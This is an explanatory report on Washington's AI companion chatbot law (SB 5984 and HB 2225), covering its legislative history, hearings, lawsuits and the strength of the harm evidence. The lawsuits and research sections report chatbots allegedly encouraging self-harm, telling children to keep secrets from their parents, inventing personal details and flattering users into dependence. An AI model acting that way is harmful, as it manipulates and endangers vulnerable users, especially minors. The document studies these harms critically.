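# Washington State's AI Companion Chatbot Bill (SB 5984 and HB 2225)

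## What was SB 5984, and how did it become law as HB 2225?

An AI companion chatbot is a program that keeps up something like a relationship with a user across conversations. It remembers what the user has told it, responds in emotional language, and discusses the user's personal life. In *AI Companion Chatbots Under Review*, Katy Ruckle (2025), Washington State's chief privacy officer, described such systems as simulating human-like relationships through conversation, memory and personalization. Some companies sell chatbots for this purpose, but people also use general assistants this way. In *Washington state lawmakers look to protect minors from AI chatbots*, the reporter Nate Sanford (2026) listed ChatGPT, Google Gemini and the role-play service Character.ai among the products that a bill then before the Washington legislature would cover.

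Senate Bill 5984 (SB 5984) would have required companies that offer AI companion chatbots to remind users that the chatbot is not human, and to have a procedure for spotting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to help. Users under 18 would have had extra protection from sexual content and from chatbot behavior that deepens an emotional attachment. Companies that broke the rules would have faced claims under the Consumer Protection Act (CPA), Washington's general law against unfair or deceptive business practices.

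The Senate passed SB 5984 in February 2026, but the House never voted on it. Both chambers instead passed House Bill 2225 (HB 2225), which had nearly the same text. Governor Bob Ferguson, who had asked legislators for the bill, signed it on March 24, 2026. HB 2225 as enacted (the Act) is chapter 168 of that year's laws and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### Where the bill came from

By autumn 2025, state and federal officials were looking into chatbots' effects on children. Ruckle summarized their work in a briefing on October 9, using slides she had made with ChatGPT's help. In August, 44 attorneys general, including Washington's, had warned 13 AI companies in a letter that the states would use every legal tool they had to protect children. In September, the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency, had ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor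 their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. Parents had testified before the US Senate that month, and Ruckle counted three lawsuits by parents whose children had died by suicide after using chatbots.

The slides also contained much of what later went into the Washington bill. Ruckle described a California measure requiring that minors be reminded every three hours that the chatbot is not human, and a New York one requiring operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and direct the user to crisis help. She quoted a definition from another California bill, AB 1064, which applied to a system only if it remembered past sessions, asked unprompted emotional questions and kept up a dialogue on matters personal to the user. As introduced, Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2225* (2026) has the same test in nearly the same words. Whoever drafted the bill for the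 governor had evidently seen California's language, though legislators later removed the test.

Ruckle's list of pending state proposals included no Washington chatbot bill. The only Washington bills on it were a pair from the attorney general's office that dealt mainly with social media. The governor's bill followed less than three months later.

Ferguson made the bill one of his top priorities for the session, according to OPB's *Washington lawmakers move forward with guardrails on AI detection, chatbots* (2026). His senior policy adviser, Beau Perschbacher, told a House committee in January that Ferguson had "read the media reports about teenage suicide" and the role of AI and companion chatbots, as Sanford reported. Perschbacher added that when staff discuss AI with Ferguson, he brings up his own children and how hard it is for parents to keep up with the technology. Perschbacher was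 trying to win votes for the bill, but his account of Ferguson's motives is consistent with the draft, which reserved its tightest restrictions for minors.

### Two versions of one bill

A Washington governor cannot introduce legislation, so he needs legislators to sponsor it. The printed bill has the words "by request of Governor Ferguson" after the sponsors' names, but it goes through the same committees and votes as any other bill.

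Legislators often introduce the same text in both chambers so that House and Senate committees can work on it at the same time. Officials and reporters call such a pair "companion bills". Because these bills are about companion chatbots, "Senate version" (SB 5984) and "House version" (HB 2225) are clearer names. Only one of the two needs to pass, but both chambers must pass it with identical wording.

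A bill's text can change several times along the way. A committee first hears witnesses and later votes in what Washington calls an executive session, where it may replace the sponsor's text with a rewritten version called a substitute. The chamber's Rules Committee then chooses which bills reach the floor, where the whole chamber can make floor amendments. One that replaces the entire text is called a striking amendment. The word "engrossed" in a bill's title means that the text includes floor amendments. If the second chamber changes a bill, the first chamber must agree to the changes before the bill can go to the governor, a step called concurrence. In 2026 legislators had 60 days for all of this, from January 12 to March 12.

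Representative Lisa Callan, a Democrat, prefiled the House version on December 31, 2025, before the session opened. Thirty other representatives cosponsored it. Senator Lisa Wellman, a Democrat from Bellevue, prefiled the Senate version on January 6 with eight cosponsors. One of them, Jeff Wilson, was a Republican, according to BillTrack50's *WA SB5984* (2026). Representative Ryu and Senator Shewmake, who chaired the two committees that would hear the bills, were both cosponsors, and both versions soon received hearings.

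The two versions then moved in parallel until March. The dates below come from two legislation-tracking pages, Bill Sponsor's *Washington House Bill 2225* (2026) and FastDemocracy's *Concerning regulation of artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026). The votes match the official roll calls in the Washington State Senate's *Senator Dhingra (D) Roll Call Votes* and the Washington State House of Representatives' *Roll Call Votes Representative Griffey (R-35)* (2026).

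| Step | House version (HB 2225) | Senate version (SB 5984) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefiled | December 31, 2025 | January 6, 2026 |
| First hearing | January 14 | January 20 |
| Committee substitute | January 23 | January 30 |
| Passage in its own chamber | February 17, 69–28 | February 12, 38–11 |
| Hearing in the other chamber | None | February 20 |
| Committee vote in the other chamber | February 20 | February 24 |
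| Passage in the other chamber | March 6, 43–5 | None |
| End | House concurrence March 11, 74–21; signed March 24 | Back to the Senate Rules Committee, March 12 |

### The January hearings

The House Committee on Technology, Economic Development, and Veterans held a hearing on the House version on the third morning of the session. Besides Perschbacher, the committee heard from Katie Davis, co-director of the University of Washington's Center for Digital Youth, who said researchers were seeing new manipulative designs that keep teenagers talking with AI companions about highly personal topics. Jai Jaisimha of the advocacy group Transparency Coalition.ai testified in support. Ruckle also spoke and stressed the value of letting individuals sue.

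Another witness, Jon Pincus, recorded these last two appearances in *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, which includes his testimony to the committee and his later email to it. Pincus runs a newsletter, The Nexus of Privacy, and had served on a state working group on automated decision systems.

Amy Harris, director of government affairs for the Washington Technology Industry Association, argued against the bill. Sanford quoted Harris as telling the committee that it put "sweeping liability on companies for human behavior they do not control", and that legislators risked writing a law around "rare, horrific outliers" while ignoring the many human causes of suicide. Harris was partly right about liability under the text then before the committee. Most of it required companies to take steps within their control, such as issuing a notice or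 keeping a procedure for users in crisis. But one clause required that procedure to "prevent the generation of content encouraging or describing self-harm", with no qualification, which no company that runs a language model can promise. The Act instead requires "reasonable measures" to prevent such content, which a careful company could take.

Pincus thought the bill was too weak, and he signed in as "other" rather than for or against it. He asked the committee to ban manipulative engagement techniques, such as excessive praise or feigned loneliness when a user tries to leave, for all users, not only minors. He wanted the ban to cover a chatbot's use of "I" and "me" because, in his view, first-person speech constantly implies that the chatbot is a person. He also warned that the test about unprompted emotional questions left a loophole, because a developer could escape the law altogether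 by having its chatbot make leading statements instead.

Legislators did drop the test about questions. They kept the ban on manipulative techniques limited to minors, and the Act's eight examples do not include first-person speech. It is hard to tell whether Pincus's testimony contributed to the change, because others also had doubts about the definition.

Six days later the Senate Committee on Environment, Energy and Technology took up the Senate version. Pincus writes in *SB 5984 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony* that Jaisimha spoke again and pointed to some confusion in the definitions. Another speaker, whom Pincus does not name, suggested moving the protections for adults into a separate bill because of a recent federal executive order about state AI laws. Pincus opposed the split. He wrote that legislators who wanted a bill only about children could merge this one into a pending online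 child-safety bill, but that a law that left out adults would amount to permission to manipulate them.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology and communications firms, also took the position "other", in a letter to the committee, CCIA (2026). An industry lobby and a privacy campaigner who wanted a stricter bill thus ended up in the same column of the sign-in sheet, which makes counts of who was "for" and "against" a poor guide to opinion on this bill. (The letter also puts the hearing on January 21. The committee's own page, Washington State Legislature's *Senate Environment, Energy & Technology 1/20/2026 1:30 PM* (2026), has it a day earlier.)

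Sanford also reported that Wellman had been alarmed by lawsuits and news reports about people who died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. Wellman said, "I have not seen what I would call responsible oversight". She thought that states had to act because Congress had not. Character.ai, one of the companies most affected by the bill, had just agreed to settle a suit by the family of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself. Its head of safety engineering, Deniz Demir, said in a statement that the company was reviewing the proposal and would welcome working with lawmakers.

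### From committee to the floor

The House committee had two rival rewrites before it when it met to vote on January 23. One came from Representative Thomas, the second-named sponsor, and the other from Representative Barnard, the committee's senior minority-party member. The day before, Pincus wrote to the members and urged them to reject Barnard's draft and a separate Barnard amendment because he thought both weakened enforcement. Pincus wrote that Thomas's draft extended the rules for minors to any chatbot directed to minors, required the "not human" notice in every case, and added a notice that the chatbot is not a health care professional. He admitted that he had not had time to read the exact wording.

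The majority adopted a substitute and recommended passage. Some members voted against it, and others made no recommendation. The Act matches Thomas's draft, as Pincus described it, on chatbots directed to minors and on the unconditional notice. It has no notice about health care.

The Senate committee approved its own substitute a week later. On February 12, the full Senate adopted a striking amendment from Wellman, which replaced the bill's entire text for the second time in two weeks, and passed the bill the same day. The House took up its version on February 17, the last day before its cutoff. BillTrack50's *WA HB2225* (2026) lists three floor amendments from Barnard and two striking amendments from Callan. The House adopted one of Callan's striking amendments, as amended, by 60 to 31 at 12:31 p.m. and passed the bill six minutes later.

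Each chamber now had the other's bill. At 10:30 a.m. on February 20, the House committee opened a hearing on the Senate version while the Senate committee was voting on the House version. The senators held no hearing on HB 2225, having heard the Senate version a month before. The Nexus of Privacy's *SB 5984 (AI Companion Chatbots)* guesses that the leaders kept both bills alive so they could use whichever chamber had floor time to spare near the end of the session. That seems plausible, since either bill would have done the job and floor time is usually what bills lack in March.

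On March 6, the Senate amended the House version, HB 2225, and passed it 43 to 5. Wellman and Senator Boehnke, the ranking member of the Senate committee, had each filed amendments. The House agreed to the Senate's changes on the evening of March 11, with one day of the session left.

That made the Senate version redundant. The House committee had approved it on February 24 with an amendment, which the House never took up. On March 12 a resolution sent SB 5984 back to the Senate Rules Committee, according to LegiList's *SB 5984* (2026). The bill then lapsed because 2026 was the second year of the two-year legislature, and bills can carry over only from the first year to the second.

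### What had changed, and who voted for it

The text that the Senate passed in February, Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 5984* (2026), matches the text that became law, Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), almost line for line. Both place the same duties on companies, but they differ in which products they cover. The Act adds an exclusion for narrow educational tools and slightly widens the one for games. It also omits the Senate bill's exemption for general-purpose AI models, which applied unless someone offered them as companions or they behaved like companions.

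The Act differs more from the December draft. Legislators widened the definition of a companion chatbot and lengthened the list of manipulative techniques from three examples to eight. The draft required the "not human" notice only where a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, while the Act always requires it. But legislators also softened the ban on manipulative techniques and the duty to prevent content about self-harm, so that both now require only "reasonable measures". A company that runs a chatbot is therefore more likely to be covered than under the December draft, but less likely to break the law through a single bad output.

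These changes explain some contradictions in press coverage. In January, Sanford described reminders every three hours, while in March OPB described hourly reminders without saying which users would get them. The Act requires a reminder at least every three hours for users in general, and at least every hour when the company knows that the user is a minor or directs the chatbot to minors.

The enforcement section, which makes a violation of the Act a violation of the CPA, has the same wording in the December draft, the Senate's February text and the Act. The technology industry had opposed this section because the CPA allows individuals, as well as the attorney general, to sue. In late February, KNKX (2026) reported that a trade association was worried about the additional liability for developers. Industry objections may well have helped to soften the two commands, but the Act still allows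 private lawsuits.

Support grew during the session. Eleven senators voted against the Senate version in February, and five voted against the House version in March. In the House, the no votes fell from 28 to 21. Democrats held 30 of the 49 Senate seats and 59 of the 98 House seats, so even if every Democrat voted yes, at least 13 of the 19 Senate Republicans and 15 of the 39 House Republicans must have supported the Democratic governor's bill in the final votes.

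Governor Bob Ferguson signed all nine sections of HB 2225. A Washington governor can veto whole sections of a bill and sign the rest, so he could have removed the enforcement provision, which had its own section. The legislature's roll-call lists mark partially vetoed bills "PV", and HB 2225 has no such mark. TVW's *Gov. Bob Ferguson Bill Signing* (2026) is a recording of the event at the Capitol.

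### The session's other AI bills

Legislators took up several other AI bills that winter, and most of them failed. HB 1170, on disclosures for AI-generated images, video and audio, became chapter 167, just before the Act's chapter. It met more opposition in the House than the Act did, winning final approval there by 55 to 38. HB 2157 would have regulated "high-risk" AI systems and required companies to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The House committee heard it on the same morning as the chatbot bill and put it on the agenda again for January 23, but took no action, according to Washington State Legislature's *House Technology, Economic Development, & Veterans 1/23/2026 10:30 AM* (2026). It never came to a floor vote. SB 5956, which would have limited the use of AI for surveillance and discipline in public schools, passed the Senate by 35 to 13 but did not become law.

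## How strong is the evidence that companion chatbots harm young people?

There is good evidence that chatbots have told some children harmful things, but much weaker evidence on how often this happens and how many children are worse off because of it. Washington legislators relied mainly on lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers, figures on how many people confide in chatbots, and the views of researchers who study children's use of technology.

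### The suits against Character.ai

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.ai over the death of her 14-year-old son. According to a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn, Garcia alleged that the boy became addicted to the app, his mental health declined, and he died by suicide less than a year after he began using it. Sanford reported that, according to legal filings, the boy had formed an intense emotional relationship with a chatbot, and that shortly before he died it urged him to come home to it.

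The court made one substantive ruling. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, as Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, recounts in a review of court dockets for an app company's website. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so Conway made no finding about why the boy died. She did hold that the app was a product as far as the claims concerned defects in its design, such as an alleged lack of age checks. (Her comments on whether a chatbot's output is protected speech matter more to the law's prospects in court.)

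On January 7, 2026, a week before the House hearing on HB 2225, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. The agreement was part of a wider settlement with many claimants, and the docket does not contain its terms. Garcia dropped the case for good on October 15, and a Texas suit that two parents had brought on behalf of minors ended on October 21. Neither case produced a ruling on the merits. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because it wants to avoid an expensive trial and bad publicity, so the settlements are weak evidence either way.

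Character.ai had filed for bankruptcy by then. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company had revenue problems as well as lawsuits over the deaths of minors. The families who settled will not get a court ruling on whether the company's chatbots contributed to what happened to their children.

Kentucky's attorney general has a separate suit against Character.ai, and an unredacted version of the complaint became public in October 2026. According to the complaint, as described in Oberoi (2026), *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, chatbots encouraged users, including children, to starve and injure themselves in conversations from 2025. Oberoi tested Character.ai and could not get similar responses, but that reveals little about 2025 because the company has since added safety measures.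 A reporter's test is also a poor substitute for a teenager's months of conversation.

### The suits against OpenAI

The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. They allege, among other things, that OpenAI could have blocked conversations about self-harm with technology it already used when users asked for copyrighted material, but chose not to (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

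OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said Raine had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

Even if OpenAI's factual claims are true, the family could still be right about the cause. A chatbot can make things worse for someone who was already at risk, and referrals to help do not cancel out harmful replies that come between them. The figure of 100 is also a problem for OpenAI, because if the system detected danger that many times, referring the user to help was not enough. That is a reason to doubt any law that relies heavily on referrals.

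Chat logs provide a word-for-word record of the conversations before these deaths, which most suicide cases lack. The logs show what the chatbot said, but not what the teenager would have done without it. Lawyers also choose which passages to put in a complaint, and OpenAI argues in part that a full reading of Raine's chat history gives a different picture.

The Raine case is still pending. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California (2026) coordinated it with other suits against OpenAI in San Francisco. *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026) reported twelve cases, and by July there were about two dozen. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that the litigation was expected to last for years and that plaintiffs' lawyers had told the judge the total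 could reach 50 or more cases. In August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the lead lawyers for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

The count was 33 on December 1, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides still dispute whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, which will decide whether the stricter product liability rules apply.

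Many of the plaintiffs in the 33 suits are adults or the families of adults, so the total is not a count of harmed children. Of seven suits that two legal groups filed together in November 2025, six were on behalf of adults and one was on behalf of a 17-year-old (Fortune, 2025). Four of the seven people had died.

Newer suits do involve children. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that conversations with ChatGPT had led his son to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. The family alleges that ChatGPT raised dark philosophical ideas unprompted, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when the boy spoke of suicide. He had started using ChatGPT partly for schoolwork, and his father said the family had felt he was "totally safe".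 A North Carolina couple's suit against Google reached a federal court in California in November 2026. According to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*, they claim that Gemini, on a school-issued laptop, drew their 13-year-old daughter into an obsession and coached her in planning suicide.

Neither ChatGPT nor Gemini is mainly a companion app. If the families' accounts are accurate, a law covering only products sold as companions would not have applied in either child's case.

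Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and Florida had filed a similar case in June. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent ones. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, including to parents. A state could win by showing that those claims were misleading, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The suits may reveal what OpenAI knew, but they may not settle whether ChatGPT caused harm.

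As of October 25, 2026, Moen found, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

Lawmakers have sometimes presented allegations as findings. *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), a June 2026 analysis of a California chatbot bill by the state's Senate Judiciary Committee, listed "real-world harms caused by these companion chatbots". In one account, a 17-year-old began to injure himself when a chatbot told him that his family did not love him. In another, a chatbot persuaded a 16-year-old to hide his suicidal thoughts from his parents. The footnotes cite news stories about lawsuits, one evidently the Texas case and the other Raine. No court had found either account to be true.

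*Washington Gov. Bob Ferguson calls for regulations on AI chatbot companions* (Nickelsburg, 2026) quoted Senator Wellman's more careful statement that chatbots were "being involved in child suicide". The chat logs can support this claim, which is weaker than saying that chatbots caused the suicides.

### What the usage figures measure

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of media, found that about one in three American teenagers it surveyed had used AI companions for social interaction and relationships. Sanford reported that this category included romantic role-play, emotional support, friendship and conversation practice.

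The category is broad. It would include both a 13-year-old who once used a chatbot to rehearse asking a classmate to a dance and one who talks to a chatbot for hours each night. Press reports made the finding sound narrower and more alarming. Nickelsburg, apparently citing the same survey, wrote that about a third of American teenagers "report relying on an AI chatbot for emotional support". Having used a companion for any of several social purposes is very different from relying on one emotionally.

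OpenAI estimates that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. GovTech's *Washington May Push AI Companies to Add Mental Health Safeguards* calculated that these rates come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, based on more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025. These figures measure distress among adults as well as minors.

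Neither percentage measures harm from the chatbot. Roughly a tenth of the world's population used ChatGPT weekly, and any group that large includes many people in crisis. Some would have been in the same condition without it, and some may have opened it because they were in crisis and it was available at any hour. To find an effect, a researcher would need to know how many of these people would have been suicidal anyway, and the 0.15% figure doesn't include that comparison.

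The estimates are also sensitive to small errors in detection. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one user in every thousand, it would produce 800,000 false alarms among 800 million users, equal to two-thirds of the suicide figure. The estimate could just as easily be too low, since it counts only explicit signs and people often hint. The weekly number is also hard to convert into a yearly one. If the same people appeared every week, the share over a year would still be 0.15%, but if they were different people each week, it would be almost 8%.

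The figures are still useful to a legislator because they show how often a chatbot has to respond to someone who may be in danger. If ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of those 1.2 million people, that would be 12,000 people a week. A state can reasonably want companies to have a procedure for such conversations whether or not the chatbot caused the distress. The figures therefore support the Act's requirement of a crisis protocol much better than they support the claim that chatbots make teenagers ill.

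### Research on effects

Longitudinal studies and randomized trials could give better evidence of cause and effect. A longitudinal study follows the same people over time, so it can show whether heavy users were lonely before they started using chatbots. A randomized trial assigns people by chance to use a chatbot or not, or to use different versions of one, so later differences between the groups probably come from the chatbot.

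Even a very good trial could provide little evidence about suicide. If an outcome affects one teenager in 10,000 each year and chatbot use doubles the risk, a one-year trial would need roughly 235,000 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A trial with 1,000 participants would most likely record no cases. Also, no ethics board would let researchers assign suicidal children to an untested companion. Trials are much better suited to common outcomes such as loneliness, dependence and time spent with friends, but results on those outcomes cannot confirm or refute the families' allegations.

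The California Senate Judiciary Committee reviewed some of the research in *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an April analysis of another chatbot bill, and called the full effects on people, especially children, "unknown". It added that many studies and reports point to the chatbots' addictive nature and call for further research. The committee repeated both statements in June. It was not recommending delay, and its two bills would have required much more of companies than Washington's.

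One study in the April analysis bears directly on the Washington bill. In March 2026, *Science* published "Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence", a paper by Cheng and colleagues on chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with their users. In the passage that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, the researchers argue that affirmation can weaken people's ability to correct themselves, and that companies have had little reason to reduce flattery because users like it and come back.

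Flattery's effects on how much people depend on a chatbot and what they intend to do for others are relevant to the ban on manipulative engagement techniques. Excessive praise was one of the techniques that sponsors wanted to stop. But these outcomes are different from depression or self-harm, and evidence that flattery increases dependence doesn't by itself show that dependence damages a teenager's health.

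OpenAI had raised a related concern much earlier, in its August 2024 safety report for GPT-4o, which the committee quotes. During testing, some users spoke to the model as though they shared a bond with it. One told it, "This is our last day together." OpenAI wrote that these cases seemed harmless but needed study over longer periods. It suggested that socializing with a model might reduce people's need for human company, which could help lonely people but could also damage healthy relationships. The November 2025 suits center on GPT-4o, and Fortune reported that the plaintiffs claim OpenAI released it too early despite internal warnings. The safety report shows that OpenAI had considered emotional reliance by August 2024, but a few remarks from testers don't show how common such reliance was or whether it hurt anyone.

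Companion chatbots may also have benefits, as the Act's own findings acknowledge. California's analysts wrote that, at their best, they can ease loneliness, support learning and improve social skills. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Axios' *Washington state considers sweeping new AI regulations* that ChatGPT can give people a supportive space to work through their feelings and can guide them toward friends, family or a professional. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that view, but a shy teenager could plausibly benefit from a chatbot that responds patiently, particularly if they have nobody else to talk to.

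The same chatbot feature may cause both benefit and harm. A chatbot that comforts a lonely user gives that user a reason to return, and over months the conversations could either help the user reconnect with other people or replace those relationships. In both cases, a survey of how users feel after a conversation would show a benefit. The most useful research for legislators would follow minors for a year or more and measure their friendships as well as their mood. Results from adults, or from a few weeks of use, would apply only partly to minors' long-term use.

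### Are the deaths "rare outliers"?

Amy Harris, the technology industry's witness, warned the House committee about "rare, horrific outliers". The chair, Representative Cindy Ryu, asked her, "Do you think losing a child is an extreme case and an outlier?" Harris said, "Oh no, of course not", and then called the cases "very rare, horrific responses". Ryu answered, "They do not come back to life, you know, once they die", according to GovTech.

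Ryu's answer about severity is a fair reply to the word "outlier". Governments regulate many things that kill very few of their users, because death is irreversible and the precautions impose little burden. But the answer does not address Harris's point about the complex causes of suicide, or her arguments that companies cannot predict these outcomes and that the bill would cover far more AI tools than the extreme cases justified.

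Harris had no good evidence that the cases are rare. The number of lawsuits doesn't show that they are, because a case becomes visible only if a family gets the chat history, suspects the chatbot and finds a lawyer. Focal News reported that the Habib family went three months without information while investigators in Lebanon examined the boy's devices. Other families may never look for a chat history. But some of the lawsuits may turn out to be wrong about the cause. Nobody knows the true number of cases, and Harris had as little data as the bill's supporters.

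Companies can partly predict these outcomes. OpenAI cannot tell which user will attempt suicide, but its own estimates imply that more than a million users will show explicit warning signs next week, so it can plan for that total.

Wellman thought that the deaths were only "the visible part" of the harm, and told Nickelsburg that other children had been "emotionally devastated" by AI. She conceded that "we don't necessarily know everything that's going on". If she is right, the deaths are the extreme end of a much more common harm, and the argument that they are outliers fails. But she gave no figures to show how common the harm is.

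The University of Washington researchers gave a better reason to consider more than the deaths. Katie Davis, who testified to the House committee about designs that keep teenagers talking, told a reporter that adolescents are still developing self-control and are more sensitive than adults to social feedback, which she called "a double whammy of vulnerability". Alexis Hiniker, who co-directs the Center for Digital Youth with Davis, described chatbots that share invented "personal information" to get users to open up. In transcripts Hiniker reviewed, chatbots told children, "you don't have to tell your parents, you can just talk to me."

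This evidence is of a different kind from the lawsuits. Hiniker was describing what the products do, and she had seen it in transcripts rather than in a plaintiff's complaint. A chatbot that encourages secrecy from parents is a problem even if the child comes to no visible harm, much as a stranger who said the same thing would be. It also weakens Harris's case, because a design feature can affect every child who uses the product and not only the few who end up in court. Her remarks, as GovTech reported them, do not include how many transcripts she read, how she obtained them or how often such lines appeared. Davis's point about adolescent development explains why minors might be more easily harmed, but she did not claim to have measured how many are. (Other witnesses had less to go on. A teenager from Kirkland spoke of his fear for people close to him, and a former Meta employee described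 how that company had put engagement ahead of children's safety.)

Character.ai's own conduct is also some evidence of harm. In late 2025, before Washington had a bill, the company stopped letting Americans under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. A business seldom gives up young customers without a strong reason, but the company may have concluded either that the product was unsafe for them or only that the lawsuits had made them too expensive to keep.

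The parts of the Act that impose larger burdens need stronger evidence. Reminding users that the chatbot is not human costs little, as does referring them to a crisis line, at least for a large company. Even a small chance of preventing a death would justify those duties, so Harris's objection does little to weaken the case for them. The ban on manipulative techniques requires companies to change how their products behave toward minors, and the evidence for it is mostly Hiniker's transcripts, Davis's reasoning and studies such as the one on flattery. That seems enough to justify a rule against telling children to keep secrets from their parents, but it is weaker support for restricting praise or warmth, which may also be what helps a lonely child. Harris's point about complex causes matters most for private lawsuits, because a company could face a claim over a death it did little to cause,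 and a court would have to decide the question of causation that the Garcia settlement left open.

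## Which chatbots and companies does the law cover?

The Act covers chatbots that can keep up a relationship with a user, whether or not they are sold as companions. It clearly applies to Character.ai and very probably to ChatGPT and similar general assistants. It is less certain whether it applies to customer-service bots, game characters, smart speakers and tutoring programs, especially those that remember their users. The legal duties fall on the company that offers the chatbot to people in Washington, which may not be the company that built the underlying model.

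### The definition

The enacted law defines an AI companion chatbot as an AI system that has a natural language interface, gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

Most modern chatbots meet all but the last of these conditions. The Act defines AI as machine learning and related technologies that use data to train statistical models. That covers any product built on a language model, but probably not a program that only picks from lines a person wrote in advance. A plain assistant with no persona can also qualify. The definition mentions "anthropomorphic features", which would include a name, a face or professed feelings, but the word "including" before that phrase makes them an example of human-like responses, not a separate requirement.

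The remaining requirement is that the chatbot can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The Act does not define "interaction", but it requires a notice at the start of "the interaction" and again every three hours while it continues, so an interaction seems to be a whole session rather than a single message. A chatbot that forgets everything when the user closes the window could hardly sustain a relationship across several sessions, so in most cases coverage may depend on whether the chatbot has memory. In *Washington Legislature Passes Consumer-Facing Interactive AI Bill with Private Right of Action*, an analysis for the law firm Troutman, Pinto and Nalaschi (2026) concluded that the definition could arguably cover many common chatbots so long as they recognize users between sessions.

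The Act does not define "relationship" either, and its meaning is harder to settle. It could mean a personal bond, like a friendship, or any continuing dealings, like a shop's with its customers. The Act's wording gives some support to the broader meaning. The December draft referred to a "human-like relationship", while the Act applies "human-like" only to the chatbot's responses. According to OPB, legislators modeled the bill on California's chatbot law. That law also requires that a chatbot be capable of meeting a user's "social needs" (Gluck 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*), but Washington left this requirement out.

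However, the Act's defined term is "companion", and the legislature's findings are about systems that can imitate "empathy, affection, or intimacy". A judge who read the findings first would probably want some personal element before calling a chatbot a companion. That seems the better reading, but it would be risky for a company to rely on it.

### Character.ai and ChatGPT

The Act clearly covers Character.ai. Analysts for the California Legislature named it and a rival, Replika, as platforms that their owners explicitly market as companions. Character.ai's decision to end open-ended chats for Americans under 18 does not exempt it, since the "not human" notice and the crisis protocol apply to adults too. Its bankruptcy does not change what the product is, and whoever runs the service in January 2027 will be its operator.

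The same analysts described ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as general-use models, unlike the chatbots marketed as companions. OpenAI could make the same argument in Washington, but the Act has no test based on a chatbot's marketing or main purpose. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims noted in *California Companion Chatbot Bill* that, under California's similar definition, a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether it is a companion unless an exemption applies.

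A version of ChatGPT that remembers past conversations seems to meet every part of Washington's definition. OpenAI would have trouble arguing that ChatGPT cannot sustain a relationship, because the company's 2024 safety report described testers talking to GPT-4o as though they shared a bond with it. None of the exclusions fits, since people do not use ChatGPT "only" for work or research and it is not a stand-alone device.

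People who followed the bill also assumed that it covered general-purpose chatbots. In his February testimony, published by The Nexus of Privacy, Jon Pincus complained that minors would have no protection from manipulation when the operator of a general-purpose chatbot did not know their age. That complaint makes sense only if the bill covered such chatbots. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, wrote that lawmakers' concerns extended to all-purpose services such as ChatGPT because people often use them like companions.

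OpenAI's best argument would concern a user with no account and no stored history. Even then, "able to" may describe the product rather than the particular chat. If so, switching memory off for one conversation would not affect whether the law applies.

### How legislators widened the definition

The December draft's test joined three parts with "and": memory of past sessions, unprompted emotional questions and continuing dialogue on personal matters. A chatbot that met only two was therefore outside the bill. In January, both committees made this explicit by adding the words "all of the following actions" in *Substitute House Bill 2225* and *Substitute Senate Bill 5984* (Washington State Legislature, 2026).

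Pincus therefore saw the test about questions as a loophole. A developer whose chatbot avoided that one behavior could ignore the whole law, however much the chatbot remembered and however intimate its conversations became. He suggested that, besides using leading statements, a chatbot could say it had a question but wasn't sure the user wanted to hear it. Many users would tell it to go ahead, and the question that followed would arguably be a direct response to a prompt. His argument was sound, because a company could have made either change without making its product any less absorbing.

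The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) objected to the same words for the opposite reason. It told the Senate committee that the phrase "personal or emotion-based questions" was open-ended and might cover support bots, productivity tools and wellness apps that respond to users about their goals.

Senator Wellman's striking amendment of February 12 replaced the three-part test, which was close to the language of California's AB 1064, with the current definition. The House adopted the same wording five days later. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that the new definition is similar to the one in California's SB 243, which was already law when Washington made the change.

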